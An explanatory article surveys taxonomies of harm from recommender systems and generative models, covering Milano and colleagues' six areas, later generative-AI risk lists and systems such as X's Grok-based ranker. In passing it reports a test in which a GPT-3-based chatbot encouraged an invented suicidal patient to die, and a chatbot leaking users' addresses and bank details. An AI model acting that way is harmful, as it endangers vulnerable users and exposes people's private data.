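# Taxonomies of societal harm: from recommender systems to generative models

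## What is a generative recommender, and what does a harm taxonomy do?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks existing items, such as films, news stories, hotels, jobs or other people's posts, by predicting which ones a person will want. A generative model learns the patterns of its training data and produces new text, images, audio or video. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), a model of text that developers first train on a very large body of writing and then adjust to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on LLMs.

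For years, recommender systems and generative models had different uses and different critics. By 2020, scholars had sorted the ethical problems of recommender systems into six areas, and lists of harms from generative models came later. Companies are now combining the two technologies. A generative recommender, or "Gen-RecSys" in the research literature, is a recommender system that uses a generative model to rank, explain or create items, or to converse with users. Whether the older lists of harms still fit this kind of system depends partly on how it works and partly on what the lists are for.

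### The recommendation problem

Practitioners often describe a recommender's job as finding good items. In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) consider this too broad for research. A precise definition has to specify the set of options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to evaluate the system's performance.

An online shop can easily define and measure a good recommendation. The options are the items in its catalogue, a good recommendation leads to a purchase, and the shop can check its predictions against what customers buy. This is harder for a news site. Its standard might be relevance to the reader, but server logs don't record relevance, so the site counts clicks instead, and people can click on a headline that isn't relevant to any of them. Hotel booking is harder still if the aim is to help travellers choose well, because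 a good suggestion then depends on the traveller's goals and ability to make decisions. It also matters whose interests are considered. Travellers, hotels and the booking company each get something different from the same list, and people who live next door to the hotels may have an interest in it too. Anyone whose interests the system affects is a stakeholder.

There are two classic ways of making the prediction. Suppose a bookshop has these ratings, out of five, from three customers:

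| | *Moby-Dick* | *The Old Man and the Sea* | *Emma* | *Lord Jim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Content-based filtering compares descriptions of items. The shop has tagged *Moby-Dick*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Lord Jim* "sea". Ana has read and liked the first two, so the system recommends *Lord Jim* to her, without using any data about Ben or Chloe.

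Collaborative filtering compares people and doesn't use the descriptions. Ana's ratings resemble Ben's and are nearly the reverse of Chloe's, so the system might give Ben's opinion a weight of 0.9 and Chloe's a weight of 0.1. Its prediction for Ana is the weighted average of their ratings of *Lord Jim*: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. The calculation doesn't use the fact that the book has ships in it. One drawback is that a new novel with no ratings is never recommended, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A drawback for users like Ana, as Milano and colleagues point out, is that once enough other people share their data, the system can build a fairly accurate profile even of someone who has shared very little.

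Milano and colleagues studied only systems that use one or both of these methods, because the ethical literature they reviewed had done the same. Their account of the problems therefore describes recommenders as they were before LLMs.

### What a generative model adds

*Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that developers train directly on a platform's own record of clicks, ratings and purchases from pretrained models, which are first trained on broad data unrelated to any one application. A directly trained model can draw only on the bookshop's customer records. A pretrained LLM has very likely been trained on *Lord Jim*, reviews of it and essays on Conrad, so it can connect the book with Ana's tastes even when the shop has no tags or ratings for it. It has also absorbed whatever its training text implied about what kinds of people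 read which books.

Developers can adapt such a model to the shop in several ways. They can describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the shop's data. Or they can have the system look up relevant records and add them to the request, so that the model answers from the shop's catalogue. In each case, Ana can now type that she wants something like *Moby-Dick* but short enough for a train journey, and get an answer in sentences.

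Where the LLM sits in the system varies a good deal. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, describe four positions:

- An extractor turns reviews, descriptions and purchase histories into features for the rest of the system. It might go through Ana's reviews and record a taste for moral dilemmas and a dislike of weddings.
- A re-ranker takes the books that another method has already picked out and puts them in a new order.
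- A generator produces the list itself, often with reasons attached.
- An explanation module writes the line under the book that tells Ana why it suits her. The model that writes this line may have had no part in choosing the book.

A generative recommender can produce something other than prose. In one design that Deldjoo and colleagues describe, the model writes the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. This helps with items that have little or no history.

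Deldjoo and colleagues add conversation and content creation. In conversation, the system can ask Ana what she wants and revise its list at once when she objects that the last suggestion was too gloomy. With content creation, a shopper can submit a photograph of a dress and ask for the same thing in red, and the system either finds the closest match in stock or makes the modified item. It can also create virtual try-ons and short videos for one viewer. This changes the recommendation problem, because the options are no longer a catalogue that somebody could inspect in advance, and past purchases can't be used to test a prediction about an item that did not exist until the user asked for it.

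### Systems in use

The most prominent case is X, formerly Twitter. In October 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that Grok, the LLM from his company xAI, would take over ranking content and would process more than 100 million posts a day. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok was ranking both of the platform's main feeds by November.

The name "Grok" covers more than one thing, however. X released code for its new feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and in the notes to the May update X (2026) describes the ranking model as a "Grok-based transformer". A transformer is the type of neural network on which LLMs run, and X adapted this one from Grok-1, an LLM that xAI had already made public. But the model's task is to predict behaviour. It takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares together with the candidate posts, and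 puts out the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. A separate service, Grox, classifies the content of posts, for instance to detect spam. On this description, the ranker is more like collaborative filtering than a chatbot that reads posts and picks out the interesting ones. Pagan and colleagues' finding that LLMs favour polarised posts when choosing from the text alone therefore can't be applied to X's feed without further evidence.

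X determines what counts as a good recommendation by setting the weights, which it can change at any time. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the values X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A 2 per cent chance of drawing a reply now adds 0.10 points to a post's score, down from 0.27. In October, Musk announced two more changes, which *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

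An LLM's judgement of what a post says can still influence X's feed through labels. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how posts reach users in an older codebase, which X had updated in 2025. In that code, Grok attaches 13 labels to each post. Some go to filters that remove spam, gore, adult content and violence, and some go into the ranking. This layer is off by default in the public code, and X did not publish the settings it used, so outsiders cannot tell from the code whether the labels had any effect.

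Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that Meta, too, was working on merging LLMs with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Instagram already has a tool that uses AI to summarise a user's inferred interests and lets the user correct the summary.

Attie, from the smaller social network Bluesky, is closer to the textbook idea of a generative recommender. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that Jay Graber stepped back from running Bluesky to build Attie, and unveiled it in March 2026 as a separate, invitation-only app that runs on Anthropic's Claude. A user might ask in ordinary words for electronic music from people in their network. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes Graber as saying that a coding agent then builds the feed. By October,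 Bluesky had extended Attie beyond arranging other people's posts to making small games, quizzes and polls that users can publish as websites, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Bluesky’s Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*.

### Harm, risk and the sorting of both

A harm is an outcome that damages people or their interests. A risk is the likelihood and size of a harm that may occur. If the bookshop leaks that Ana bought a guide to divorce, and her husband finds out before she has told him, Ana has suffered a harm. If nobody has opened the leaked file yet, she faces a risk, which may last for years and may never lead to harm.

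The second case is still an injury. Milano and colleagues argue that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if the damage never happens, and they compare it to a negligent doctor whose patient recovers anyway. They therefore classify harms by whether a system lowers someone's utility (roughly, their well-being) or violates their rights, and by whether it does so immediately or by exposing them to future risk. An inaccurate recommendation immediately lowers utility, while unfair treatment immediately violates a right. Experiments on users, in which a company shows altered versions of the system to selected groups, risk lowering those users' utility, and a leak of sensitive information exposes people to later violations of their rights.

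That classification is a small taxonomy, meaning an ordered set of categories, here of harms or risks, with a rule for what belongs in each. People usually draw up taxonomies for a practical purpose, such as planning evaluations. Bekavac and Mayer describe a method by Meßmer and Degeling for turning broad categories of risk into hypotheses an auditor can test and ways of measuring the result. Meßmer and Degeling warn that without such a method, audits may serve mainly to make a platform look respectable. Lawmakers also need categories. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and minors. It lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

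Taxonomies also help settle who is responsible. Milano and colleagues noticed that many proposed remedies, such as filters that users adjust, rely on users to protect themselves, which they may not be able to do. A taxonomy that lists the other parties makes this shift of responsibility easier to see.

The categories can follow different principles. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by outcome, such as inequality, polarisation or loss of diversity, and by the level at which researchers measured it: the individual, the item, the model or the whole system. The level matters because outcomes can differ from one level to another. If the bookshop shows every customer the same ten varied books, each customer may read more widely while the shop's total sales narrow to ten titles. The survey defines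 recommenders so broadly that ChatGPT counts as one, because it offers solutions to a user's request. Under a narrower definition that covers only software that selects from an existing stock, a chatbot counts only when it helps somebody choose among items.

Ma and colleagues cover only fairness, and they classify unfairness by its cause and by who is hurt. The causes are social attributes such as gender or religion, language and knowledge from pretraining, skewed data about past behaviour, and the design of the system. Those hurt are users, items and their providers, or both sides together. Hardly any studies have looked directly at how social bias affects providers. Ma and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that researchers can rarely find out a provider's gender or race, and they warn against taking it as a sign that the problem is unimportant.

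The two surveys also classify studies differently. Pappalardo and colleagues count an article under every outcome it bears on, while Ma and colleagues assign each study to one primary square. Their totals are therefore not comparable, even where the labels look alike.

The principle used to sort harms determines which differences a taxonomy can show. Suppose a job site shows women fewer engineering posts than it shows equally qualified men. A taxonomy of outcomes would class this as inequality, whether the site relies on collaborative filtering over old clicks or on an LLM that picked up the association in pretraining. A taxonomy based on who is hurt would list the women and the employers who never receive their applications, again for both versions of the site. Only a taxonomy of causes separates the two. The operator can look for a collaborative filtering fault in its own records, but the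 LLM's fault comes from pretraining, which another company may have done on text the operator has never seen. A generative recommender can therefore add a good deal to a taxonomy of causes even if it adds no new outcomes.

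## What are the six categories of recommender-system harm?

Milano and colleagues found six areas of concern in 37 works on the ethics of recommender systems: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects. By the late 2010s, writing on the subject was scattered across several disciplines, and companies kept the details of their systems secret. To collect this writing, Milano and colleagues searched five databases for works that combined "moral" or "ethic" with "recommend" and with "system" or "algorithm". They got 533 results, 417 of them from Google Scholar. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 50, and they reached the final 37 after reading these more closely and following up the citations.

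The list therefore records the concerns raised in 37 publications, not how often each harm occurs or how bad it is. Each discipline's habits also influenced the list. Among the computer science papers, five dealt with fairness and only one with autonomy. Milano and colleagues point out that fairness, privacy and opacity have established metrics, while definitions of autonomy and social harm are qualitative and more contentious.

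### The grid

Milano and colleagues sorted the six areas by combining the two distinctions described earlier, one between utility and rights and the other between immediate harm and exposure to risk. They wanted a scheme that didn't depend on any one moral theory. There is general agreement that actions and consequences both matter morally, so the scheme uses rights, which limit what anyone may do, to cover actions and utility to cover consequences. It leaves out intentions, which may also matter.

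| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility** | Inappropriate content | Opacity; questionable content |
| **Rights** | Unfair recommendations; encroachment on autonomy and identity | Privacy; social effects |

The six areas make seven entries because content appears twice. Unfairness goes in the rights row because fairness and utility can vary independently. For example, a recommendation may be unfair to someone who loses nothing by it. Privacy goes under risk because the main danger is what somebody may later do with the data, such as targeting or manipulating the person it describes.

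Some of the placements seem inconsistent with the article's own discussion. Social effects are in the rights row, yet Milano and colleagues' example of one is propaganda against vaccines, which they link to a fall in herd immunity and describe as a loss of social utility. They put opacity in the utility row, although they object to it because it diminishes the user's autonomy, which they treat as a right. One cell also changed before publication, from "biased recommendations" in the preprint to "inappropriate content" in the final version. Most of the areas contain more than one kind of wrong, so each cell is probably best read as a judgement about the main one.

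A single example makes the areas easier to compare. Suppose Maya, who has trouble sleeping, uses a video app at night. The app plays the clip it predicts she will watch longest.

### Inappropriate content

In the app's records, people awake at two in the morning watch clips about miracle sleep cures to the end, so it plays Maya one that recommends a dangerous dose of a sedative. The prediction may be excellent, because she watches the whole clip. But watch time doesn't indicate whether a clip is safe or whether it offends the viewer.

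The remedies that Milano and colleagues reviewed add this missing information as a filter. In 2011, Souali and colleagues proposed screening recommendations against a database of a region's accepted cultural norms. In 2016, Tang and Winoto proposed a filter that each user adjusts. Rodriguez and Watkins more ambitiously imagined a recommender that would help people live deeply engaged lives. Milano and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, since philosophers have argued for millennia about what a good life is. They also warn that a government could use an "ethical filter" to keep citizens away from politically sensitive material. Even a filter that Maya sets herself would reveal something about her if she used it to block clips about miscarriage.

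This is the least tidy of the six areas. It also includes Dimitris Paraschakis's work on online shops, which identified five sources of trouble: user profiling, data publishing, algorithm design, interface design, and experiments on users. Hardly any of this concerns content. Milano and colleagues gave experiments on users as their example of a risk to utility when they introduced the grid, but the finished version has no separate entry for such experiments.

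### Privacy

Privacy risks arise at four stages:

1. **Collection.** The app records what Maya watches, or passes the record to an advertiser, without her consent.
2. **Storage.** Somebody steals the records, or works out which of the supposedly anonymous viewing histories is hers.
3. **Inference.** The app concludes from her viewing that she is probably depressed. She may have agreed to share her history without realising that it could support this conclusion. A colleague who glances at her home screen on the train, and sees what the app recommends, might conclude the same.
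4. **Modelling from other people's data.** Maya's sister installs the app and watches only three clips. Thousands of other users watched the same three and then searched for antidepressants, so the app can make a fair guess about her as well.

Existing remedies mostly address the first two stages. Engineers can keep user data in separate databases or encrypt it, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation set rules for collection, use and storage. The fourth stage is much harder to remedy, because the data that exposes Maya's sister belongs to other people, who may all have consented to its use. Milano and colleagues think it may be impossible to shield individuals completely from such inferences. They add that the ability to draw them could be welcome in medical research but troubling in recruitment or finance.

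The grid's label of "exposure to risk" fits a stolen database well but the first stage less well, since taking someone's data without consent seems to violate a right immediately, whether or not anybody misuses the data afterwards.

### Autonomy and personal identity

Maya means to watch one clip and go to sleep, but an hour later she is still watching. The app has steered her by choosing what comes next, limiting what she sees, and favouring clips she finds hard to turn off. The anthropologist Nick Seaver compares recommenders to traps, and calls measures of how well a service retains its users "captivation metrics". A trap works only if its maker understands how the prey behaves, and the app similarly exploits Maya's choices rather than overriding them. Since recommenders are now too common to escape, Seaver's comparison leads Milano and colleagues to ask how users can make the traps work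 for them.

This category is hard to apply because every recommender narrows people's options, and must do so to be useful. Milano and colleagues describe a range from benign (removing irrelevant options) through questionable (persuasion and nudging) to malign (manipulation and coercion), but they don't give a test for where one ends and the next begins. If Maya had asked the app for something to keep her awake on a night shift, the same hour of clips would have served her well.

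The less familiar argument, about identity, comes from the philosopher Katja de Vries, who holds that people understand who they are partly through the categories others assign them. Maya can recognise herself as an insomniac, and can accept or resist the label. The app might instead put her in a group of people who watch rain sounds followed by knife-sharpening, a category that is statistically useful but means nothing to her. The group also shifts as other people's behaviour changes, so the app may start treating her as a different sort of person in a week when she watches nothing. On this view, the system helps to construct her identity, whereas on a user-centred account it only detects her tastes.

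### Opacity

Explanations might help with both of these problems, because Maya could see why the app chose a clip and how it had classified her. Milano and colleagues distinguish factual explanations, which give the reasons for the choice, from counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. For example, Maya wouldn't have got this clip if she hadn't watched two about melatonin.

Good factual explanations are hard to produce. Collaborative filtering resembles word of mouth, except that Maya knows nothing about the thousands of strangers whose viewing determined her recommendation, so she can't judge it as she would a friend's advice. The full calculation may also be too complex to explain. A short line such as "because you watched rain sounds" may satisfy her and speed up her choice without matching what the system did. Satisfaction, speed and accuracy are separate standards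 for an explanation, so a company that tests only the first two could easily end up with explanations that are pleasing but false.

Explaining a recommendation can also change what the app recommends. If the app labels a clip as the most popular one, more people will want to watch it, which makes it more popular and leads the app to recommend it more often. A few clips may then take most of the audience, so transparency towards viewers can harm the creators of other clips.

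### Fairness

Two ideas from 2017 underlie this category: one about where unfairness comes from, and the other about who suffers it.

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, identified two faults in the data. Population imbalance occurs when some types of user are more common than others. Observation bias occurs when types of user differ in which items they tend to rate. Their example is a system that recommends university courses. Few women in the data enjoy science and engineering, so the system underestimates the interest of those who do. It then rarely recommends these courses to women, so women rarely rate them and the system gets no evidence of its error. Milano and colleagues attribute observation bias to feedback from the system's own recommendations. Yao and Huang's definition also covers gaps with other causes, since human advisers can steer women away from engineering too.

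They tested this with 400 simulated students and 300 courses. Students who enjoyed science liked a science course with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2, regardless of gender. In the balanced population, half of each gender enjoyed science. In the imbalanced one, only a fifth of the women did, compared with four-fifths of the men. The average woman therefore liked a science course with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the average man with probability 0.68. A system that has only a student's gender and a few ratings will tend to shift its prediction for a woman who loves physics towards the lower figure. Each fault made a standard form of collaborative filtering less fair, and the two together made it even less fair.

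Measuring the unfairness takes some care. A simple standard would require the same average predicted rating for men and women, but if their tastes really differ, this makes the recommendations worse. Yao and Huang compare errors instead. Their "value unfairness" is:

value unfairness = average over all items of |women's error − men's error|

Here a group's error on an item is its average predicted rating minus its average true rating. Suppose the system rates women's interest in a physics course 0.5 points too low and men's 0.5 points too high. Value unfairness for that course is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1. A second measure, "absolute unfairness", compares only the sizes of the errors, so it is 0 even though women miss a course they would enjoy and men are recommended one they wouldn't. The other two measures count only underestimates or only overestimates. Underestimates matter more when missing a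 recommendation is harmful, and overestimates when checking each suggestion takes a lot of time. Yao and Huang could reduce any one of the four without losing much accuracy, but reducing one could make another worse, so an operator still has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

The question of who suffers comes from *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017), which distinguishes three cases. Fairness to consumers, or C-fairness, concerns the people who receive recommendations. A bank that recommends its own credit cards needs to consider only this kind, because it is the sole provider. Fairness to providers, or P-fairness, concerns those who supply the items. On Kiva, a website for interest-free loans to entrepreneurs in poor countries, the lenders are in effect donors, so the concern is whether the money is distributed fairly among borrowers. CP-fairness covers both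 sides. A rental housing site may need to show minority tenants the same quality of flat as white tenants and send minority landlords equally good tenants.

Burke's categories concern groups that need protection, such as women or ethnic minorities, and sometimes newcomers to a market. Milano and colleagues describe them more loosely, as a user's interest in relevant recommendations and a provider's interest in reaching likely customers. On that reading, almost any poor recommendation could count as unfair, and fairness would overlap heavily with accuracy.

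In Maya's case, C-fairness is at stake if the app rarely shows engineering clips to women and she would have liked them. P-fairness is at stake if a sleep doctor starts posting sound advice and the app never plays it because nobody has watched it yet. Adding variety to Maya's feed doesn't necessarily help the doctor, since everyone might get the same mix, as with the bookshop's ten varied books. Burke suggests giving providers an artificial currency to bid for places. If 1,800 units are split equally between a group of 10 protected providers and a group of 90 others, each protected provider gets 90 units and each of the others gets 10.

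*Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, found that the large majority of studies dealt with only one side of fairness, and identified the lack of work on several sides at once as an important gap.

### Social effects

Recommender systems can create filter bubbles by showing many people more of what they have already watched, so that each may rarely see a differing view. For example, after Maya watches one clip that blames her insomnia on a vaccine, the app plays her more like it. Milano and colleagues regard filter bubbles as a danger to public debate and democratic institutions. They present this as a risk that follows from the systems' design, and don't estimate how common it is.

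A different mechanism is popularity, since a small, very active group can push an item up until the system recommends it to everyone. *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018) treats Twitter's trending topics as an election repeated every few minutes, with each use of a hashtag as a vote. Of the roughly 15 million users in the United States covered by the data, an average of 0.052 per cent, or about 7,800 people, took part in any one round in July 2017. Most trending topics had the support of less than 0.001 per cent, or fewer than 150 people. Chakraborty and colleagues worked from a 1 per cent sample of tweets, so the true shares were probably higher, and they didn't know whether Twitter counted repeated posts by the same person. Trending lists are also the same for everyone in a region, unlike Maya's feed. Still, the figures suggest that a campaign wouldn't need many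 people.

Vote splitting makes this easier. In one of their examples, 100 people choose two winners from five items. Two moderate items on one theme get 30 and 9 first choices, and two on another theme get 20 and 19. An extreme item gets 22 first choices, and the other 78 people all rank it last. If only first choices count, the extreme item wins a place because supporters of the second theme split their 39 votes.

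The proposed solution is the single transferable vote, an electoral system that passes votes from eliminated candidates to each voter's next choice. In tests on real data, it picked topics whose supporters were more representative of Twitter's users. But it needs a full ranking from every user, including those who never post, so the system has to infer what silent users would prefer. Milano and colleagues count this kind of inference about people who have revealed little as a privacy risk. Improving one category can make another worse, which is one reason they want designers to consider the problems together.

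### The people the literature left out

Milano and colleagues' main criticism is that nearly all the works they reviewed judge a system from the position of the person who receives the recommendation. The debate about polarisation was a partial exception. If Maya uses the app to find cartoons for her son, his interests matter, even though the app predicts her viewing. The interests of operators are missing as well. Online shops often promote unpopular products to clear their stock, which a user-centred account can treat only as a "bias" that reduces accuracy. Milano and colleagues say the shop may have a legitimate interest in doing this. Calling it a bias makes it harder to ask how much accuracy customers should give up for the shop's benefit.

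The same focus on the user affects the proposed remedies. Paraschakis proposed controls that would let users restrict the use of their data, filter out marketing and refuse to take part in experiments. Milano and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility to users. Maya would have to understand the settings, predict what the app might infer from her history, and keep her choices up to date. People with more expertise would get better protection. Strong privacy settings might suggest that she has something to hide, and if enough people opted out, recommendations could get worse for everyone. Even if everyone used the controls, they would do little about the fourth privacy stage.

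These are good reasons not to rely on user controls alone, but a filter that stops sleep-cure clips would still help Maya tonight. The objection applies when a company offers the filter instead of checking what it recommends.

In a follow-up paper, *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi name four groups of stakeholders (users, providers, the system's operator and society) and say that the grid applies to each. Their examples include a wildlife reserve that suffers because an app keeps recommending a route nearby, and a dating site that loses its customers whenever it finds them a perfect match. The rest of their analysis uses only the utility row because, they say, designers find consequences easier to build into software. They add that this isn't an endorsement of judging by consequences alone. But they had earlier placed fairness, autonomy,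 privacy and social effects in the rights row, so using only the utility row leaves out four of the six areas.

The criticism still holds. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) says that research has focused "almost exclusively" on the end user's experience. It also counts as stakeholders people upstream, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when the app recommends someone else's recording of their song, and people downstream, such as children whose teacher picks their books from a recommended list. These stakeholders are hard to study partly because the usual research datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the consumer.

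### How the list changed

Later authors found the six areas more useful than the grid. Bonicalzi and colleagues discussed much the same concerns in 2023. *A Review of Modern Recommender Systems Using Generative Models (Gen-RecSys)* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, April 2024) listed six categories of harm for traditional recommenders, without the grid and with new labels, then added some problems specific to generative models. Silvia Milano was one of its co-authors.

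| Preprint | Published article, 2020 | Review, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical content | Inappropriate content | Content |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy violations and data misuse |
| Autonomy and personal identity | Autonomy and personal identity | Threats to human autonomy and well-being |
| Opacity | Opacity | Transparency and accountability |
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| Polarisation and social manipulability | Social effects | Harmful social effects such as filter bubbles, polarisation and manipulability |

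Some of the changes affect what the categories cover. Well-being replaces personal identity in the labels, which removes the argument that a system can disrupt people's sense of who they are by sorting them into groups they can't recognise. Maya's lost sleep clearly fits under well-being. Opacity concerned only whether anyone could understand a recommendation, and accountability adds the question of who has to answer for it.

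Dropping the grid also loses two distinctions. "Autonomy and well-being" puts a violation of rights and a loss of utility under one label, and the new list doesn't separate harms that have happened from risks of harm. An auditor who finds that the app has left Maya's viewing history unprotected can file this under privacy in either version, but only the grid would also require the auditor to record that nobody has yet used the data against her.

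## What do the taxonomies for generative models contain?

The best-known taxonomy for generative models began as a list of 21 risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021. Other researchers extended it to images or built new taxonomies with different methods. Weidinger and a partly new team merged the results in 2023, and researchers at MIT later used a version of the list to organize a database of more than 1,700 risks. That database is in active use in 2026, and the earlier papers now matter mainly as the source of its categories.

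### The 2021 list

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from news reports and the work of civil society groups. They added others from their own experience. They finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so many of their examples concern GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020. The 21 risks fall into six areas:

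1. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity. The model reproduces prejudice from its training text. In one test, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases.
2. Information hazards. The model gives out true information that does harm, such as somebody's home address.
3. Misinformation harms. The model gives out false or misleading information.
4. Malicious uses. Somebody uses the model to do harm on purpose, for example to write scam emails.
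5. Human-computer interaction harms. Because the model converses like a person, users trust it too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private.
6. Automation, access and environmental harms. Widespread use of the model worsens jobs, consumes energy or benefits some groups more than others.

Weidinger and colleagues name a mechanism for each area, but the mechanisms differ in kind. The first three areas depend on what the text contains. Malicious uses depend on what the user intends, and human-computer interaction harms depend on the product talking. The last area depends on who gains and who loses. A scam email is false, so it could count as misinformation, but it goes under malicious uses because the sender means to deceive.

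Sorting harms by mechanism helps identify remedies. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Its developer could have prevented this by removing these details from the data. But if a model correctly guesses a user's religion from the way she writes, there may be nothing to remove, because the model has relied on patterns in other people's writing. Weidinger and colleagues list the two as separate risks, although both violate someone's privacy.

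The taxonomy also labelled risks as "observed" or "anticipated". All three misinformation risks counted as observed, and all four malicious uses as anticipated. A risk could count as observed without anyone having been harmed. The evidence for harmful medical advice was a test by medical practitioners in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 encouraged an invented suicidal patient to die. The evidence that models lead users into unethical acts was that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour. This doesn't show that any user behaved worse. Disinformation counted as anticipated, even though a student's GPT-3 blog post had already reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, with few readers noticing that a machine had written it.

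The team chose not to cover harms from training a model, such as the working conditions of the people who label its data, or risks that arise only in particular applications. They also excluded models that combine text with images, and any risk that depended on abilities they thought were several years away.

### Images and the people in them

*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) addresses one of these omissions. A text-to-image model, such as DALL-E or Midjourney, makes a picture from a written description. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also worked on the 2021 list, which influenced the typology.

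Bird and colleagues began with eight papers and used them to search for more. The search returned over 300, of which 43 were useful, and they found another 40 by hand. They chose three broad categories in advance (discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation). They derived most of their 22 types of risk from the papers, then looked for gaps in the literature. Four of the 22 types are listed without a source: religious bias and ageism, bias against dialects, psychological harm from moderating images before a model's release, and cybersecurity threats.

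They use "anticipated" and "observed" too, but in their table an "observed" risk is one that somebody has investigated empirically. For example, Wolfe and colleagues found that a Stable Diffusion model produced sexualised images more than 30 per cent of the time for prompts about girls as young as 12. For boys of any age, neither of the models they tested did so more than 11 per cent of the time.

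The list of six stakeholder groups is more original. Four are developers, users, regulators and "affected parties", meaning people whom the images influence. Bird and colleagues add data sources, who made the images in the training data, and data subjects, who appear in them. If a wedding photographer puts her pictures online and a company trains a model on them, she may be happy with this while the bride is not, so asking only the photographer for consent isn't enough.

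Some harms fit awkwardly into the three categories. Bird and colleagues put artists' loss of work under discrimination and exclusion, and privacy infringement under harmful misuse, even though a model can reproduce a private photograph when nobody has asked for it. They define misuse to include unintentional use, and accept that their categories overlap.

### Sorting by harm and by what can be measured

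Bird and colleagues note the type of harm beside each risk. Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, made the type of harm their main principle. They reviewed 172 works of computing research and covered algorithmic systems in general, so their taxonomy applies to recommenders as well as to chatbots. It has five categories, and a single recruitment system could cause harm in all of them:

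- Representational harm: the system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group, for example by always describing nurses as women.
- Allocative harm: it deprives people of opportunities or resources, for example by offering women fewer interviews.
- Quality-of-service harm: it works worse for some groups, for example by misunderstanding applicants with certain accents.
- Interpersonal harm: it damages people's relationships, health or control over their lives. This includes violations of privacy, such as telling a manager about an applicant's illness.
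- Social-system harm: it damages society more widely, for example by deepening inequality between regions.

This arrangement makes it easy to see what has happened to people, but it can obscure the cause. The women lose their interviews whether the system learned from an employer's old decisions or from a vast collection of web pages.

In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) started from what an evaluator can measure. They brought together thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government for two workshops, one to work out categories and the other to discuss whether anyone could evaluate them. Thirty more researchers joined a later session, and literature reviews took another year.

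The result has two parts. One covers the "base system", meaning a model and its components, such as the training data, before anyone has chosen an application. It has seven categories:

- bias, including stereotypes and other representational harms
- sensitive content, such as hate speech, and the cultural values a model reflects
- worse performance for some groups than for others
- privacy
- the financial cost of the system
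- its environmental cost, including carbon emissions
- the human work of preparing data and moderating content

The other part covers effects that an evaluator can study only in society. Its five categories are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

An engineer can estimate the energy needed to train a model without knowing what it will be used for, but nobody can find out whether people trust it too much until they are using it. The base-system part also restores burdens that the 2021 list had left out, including the work of labelling data and removing disturbing material.

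The division is imperfect because some of the base categories still depend on context. Solaiman and colleagues point out that tests for bias have centred on groups protected under United States and United Nations guidelines, although categories such as race mean different things in different places. A test for stereotypes can also flag a fairly neutral fact, for instance that lactose intolerance is common in a certain population. An evaluation done "without context" therefore probably still reflects the context of whoever wrote the test.

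### The 2023 merger

By late 2023 there were separate taxonomies for text, images and audio, but few people knew which of the risks could be tested for. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) merged the existing lists to find out. The merged taxonomy again has six areas and 21 entries, but the entries are not all the same. Human-computer interaction harms became "human autonomy and integrity harms", which include persuasion, manipulation, overreliance and the use of someone's face, voice or artistic work without consent. The taxonomy also added the conditions of data workers, under socioeconomic and environmental harms.

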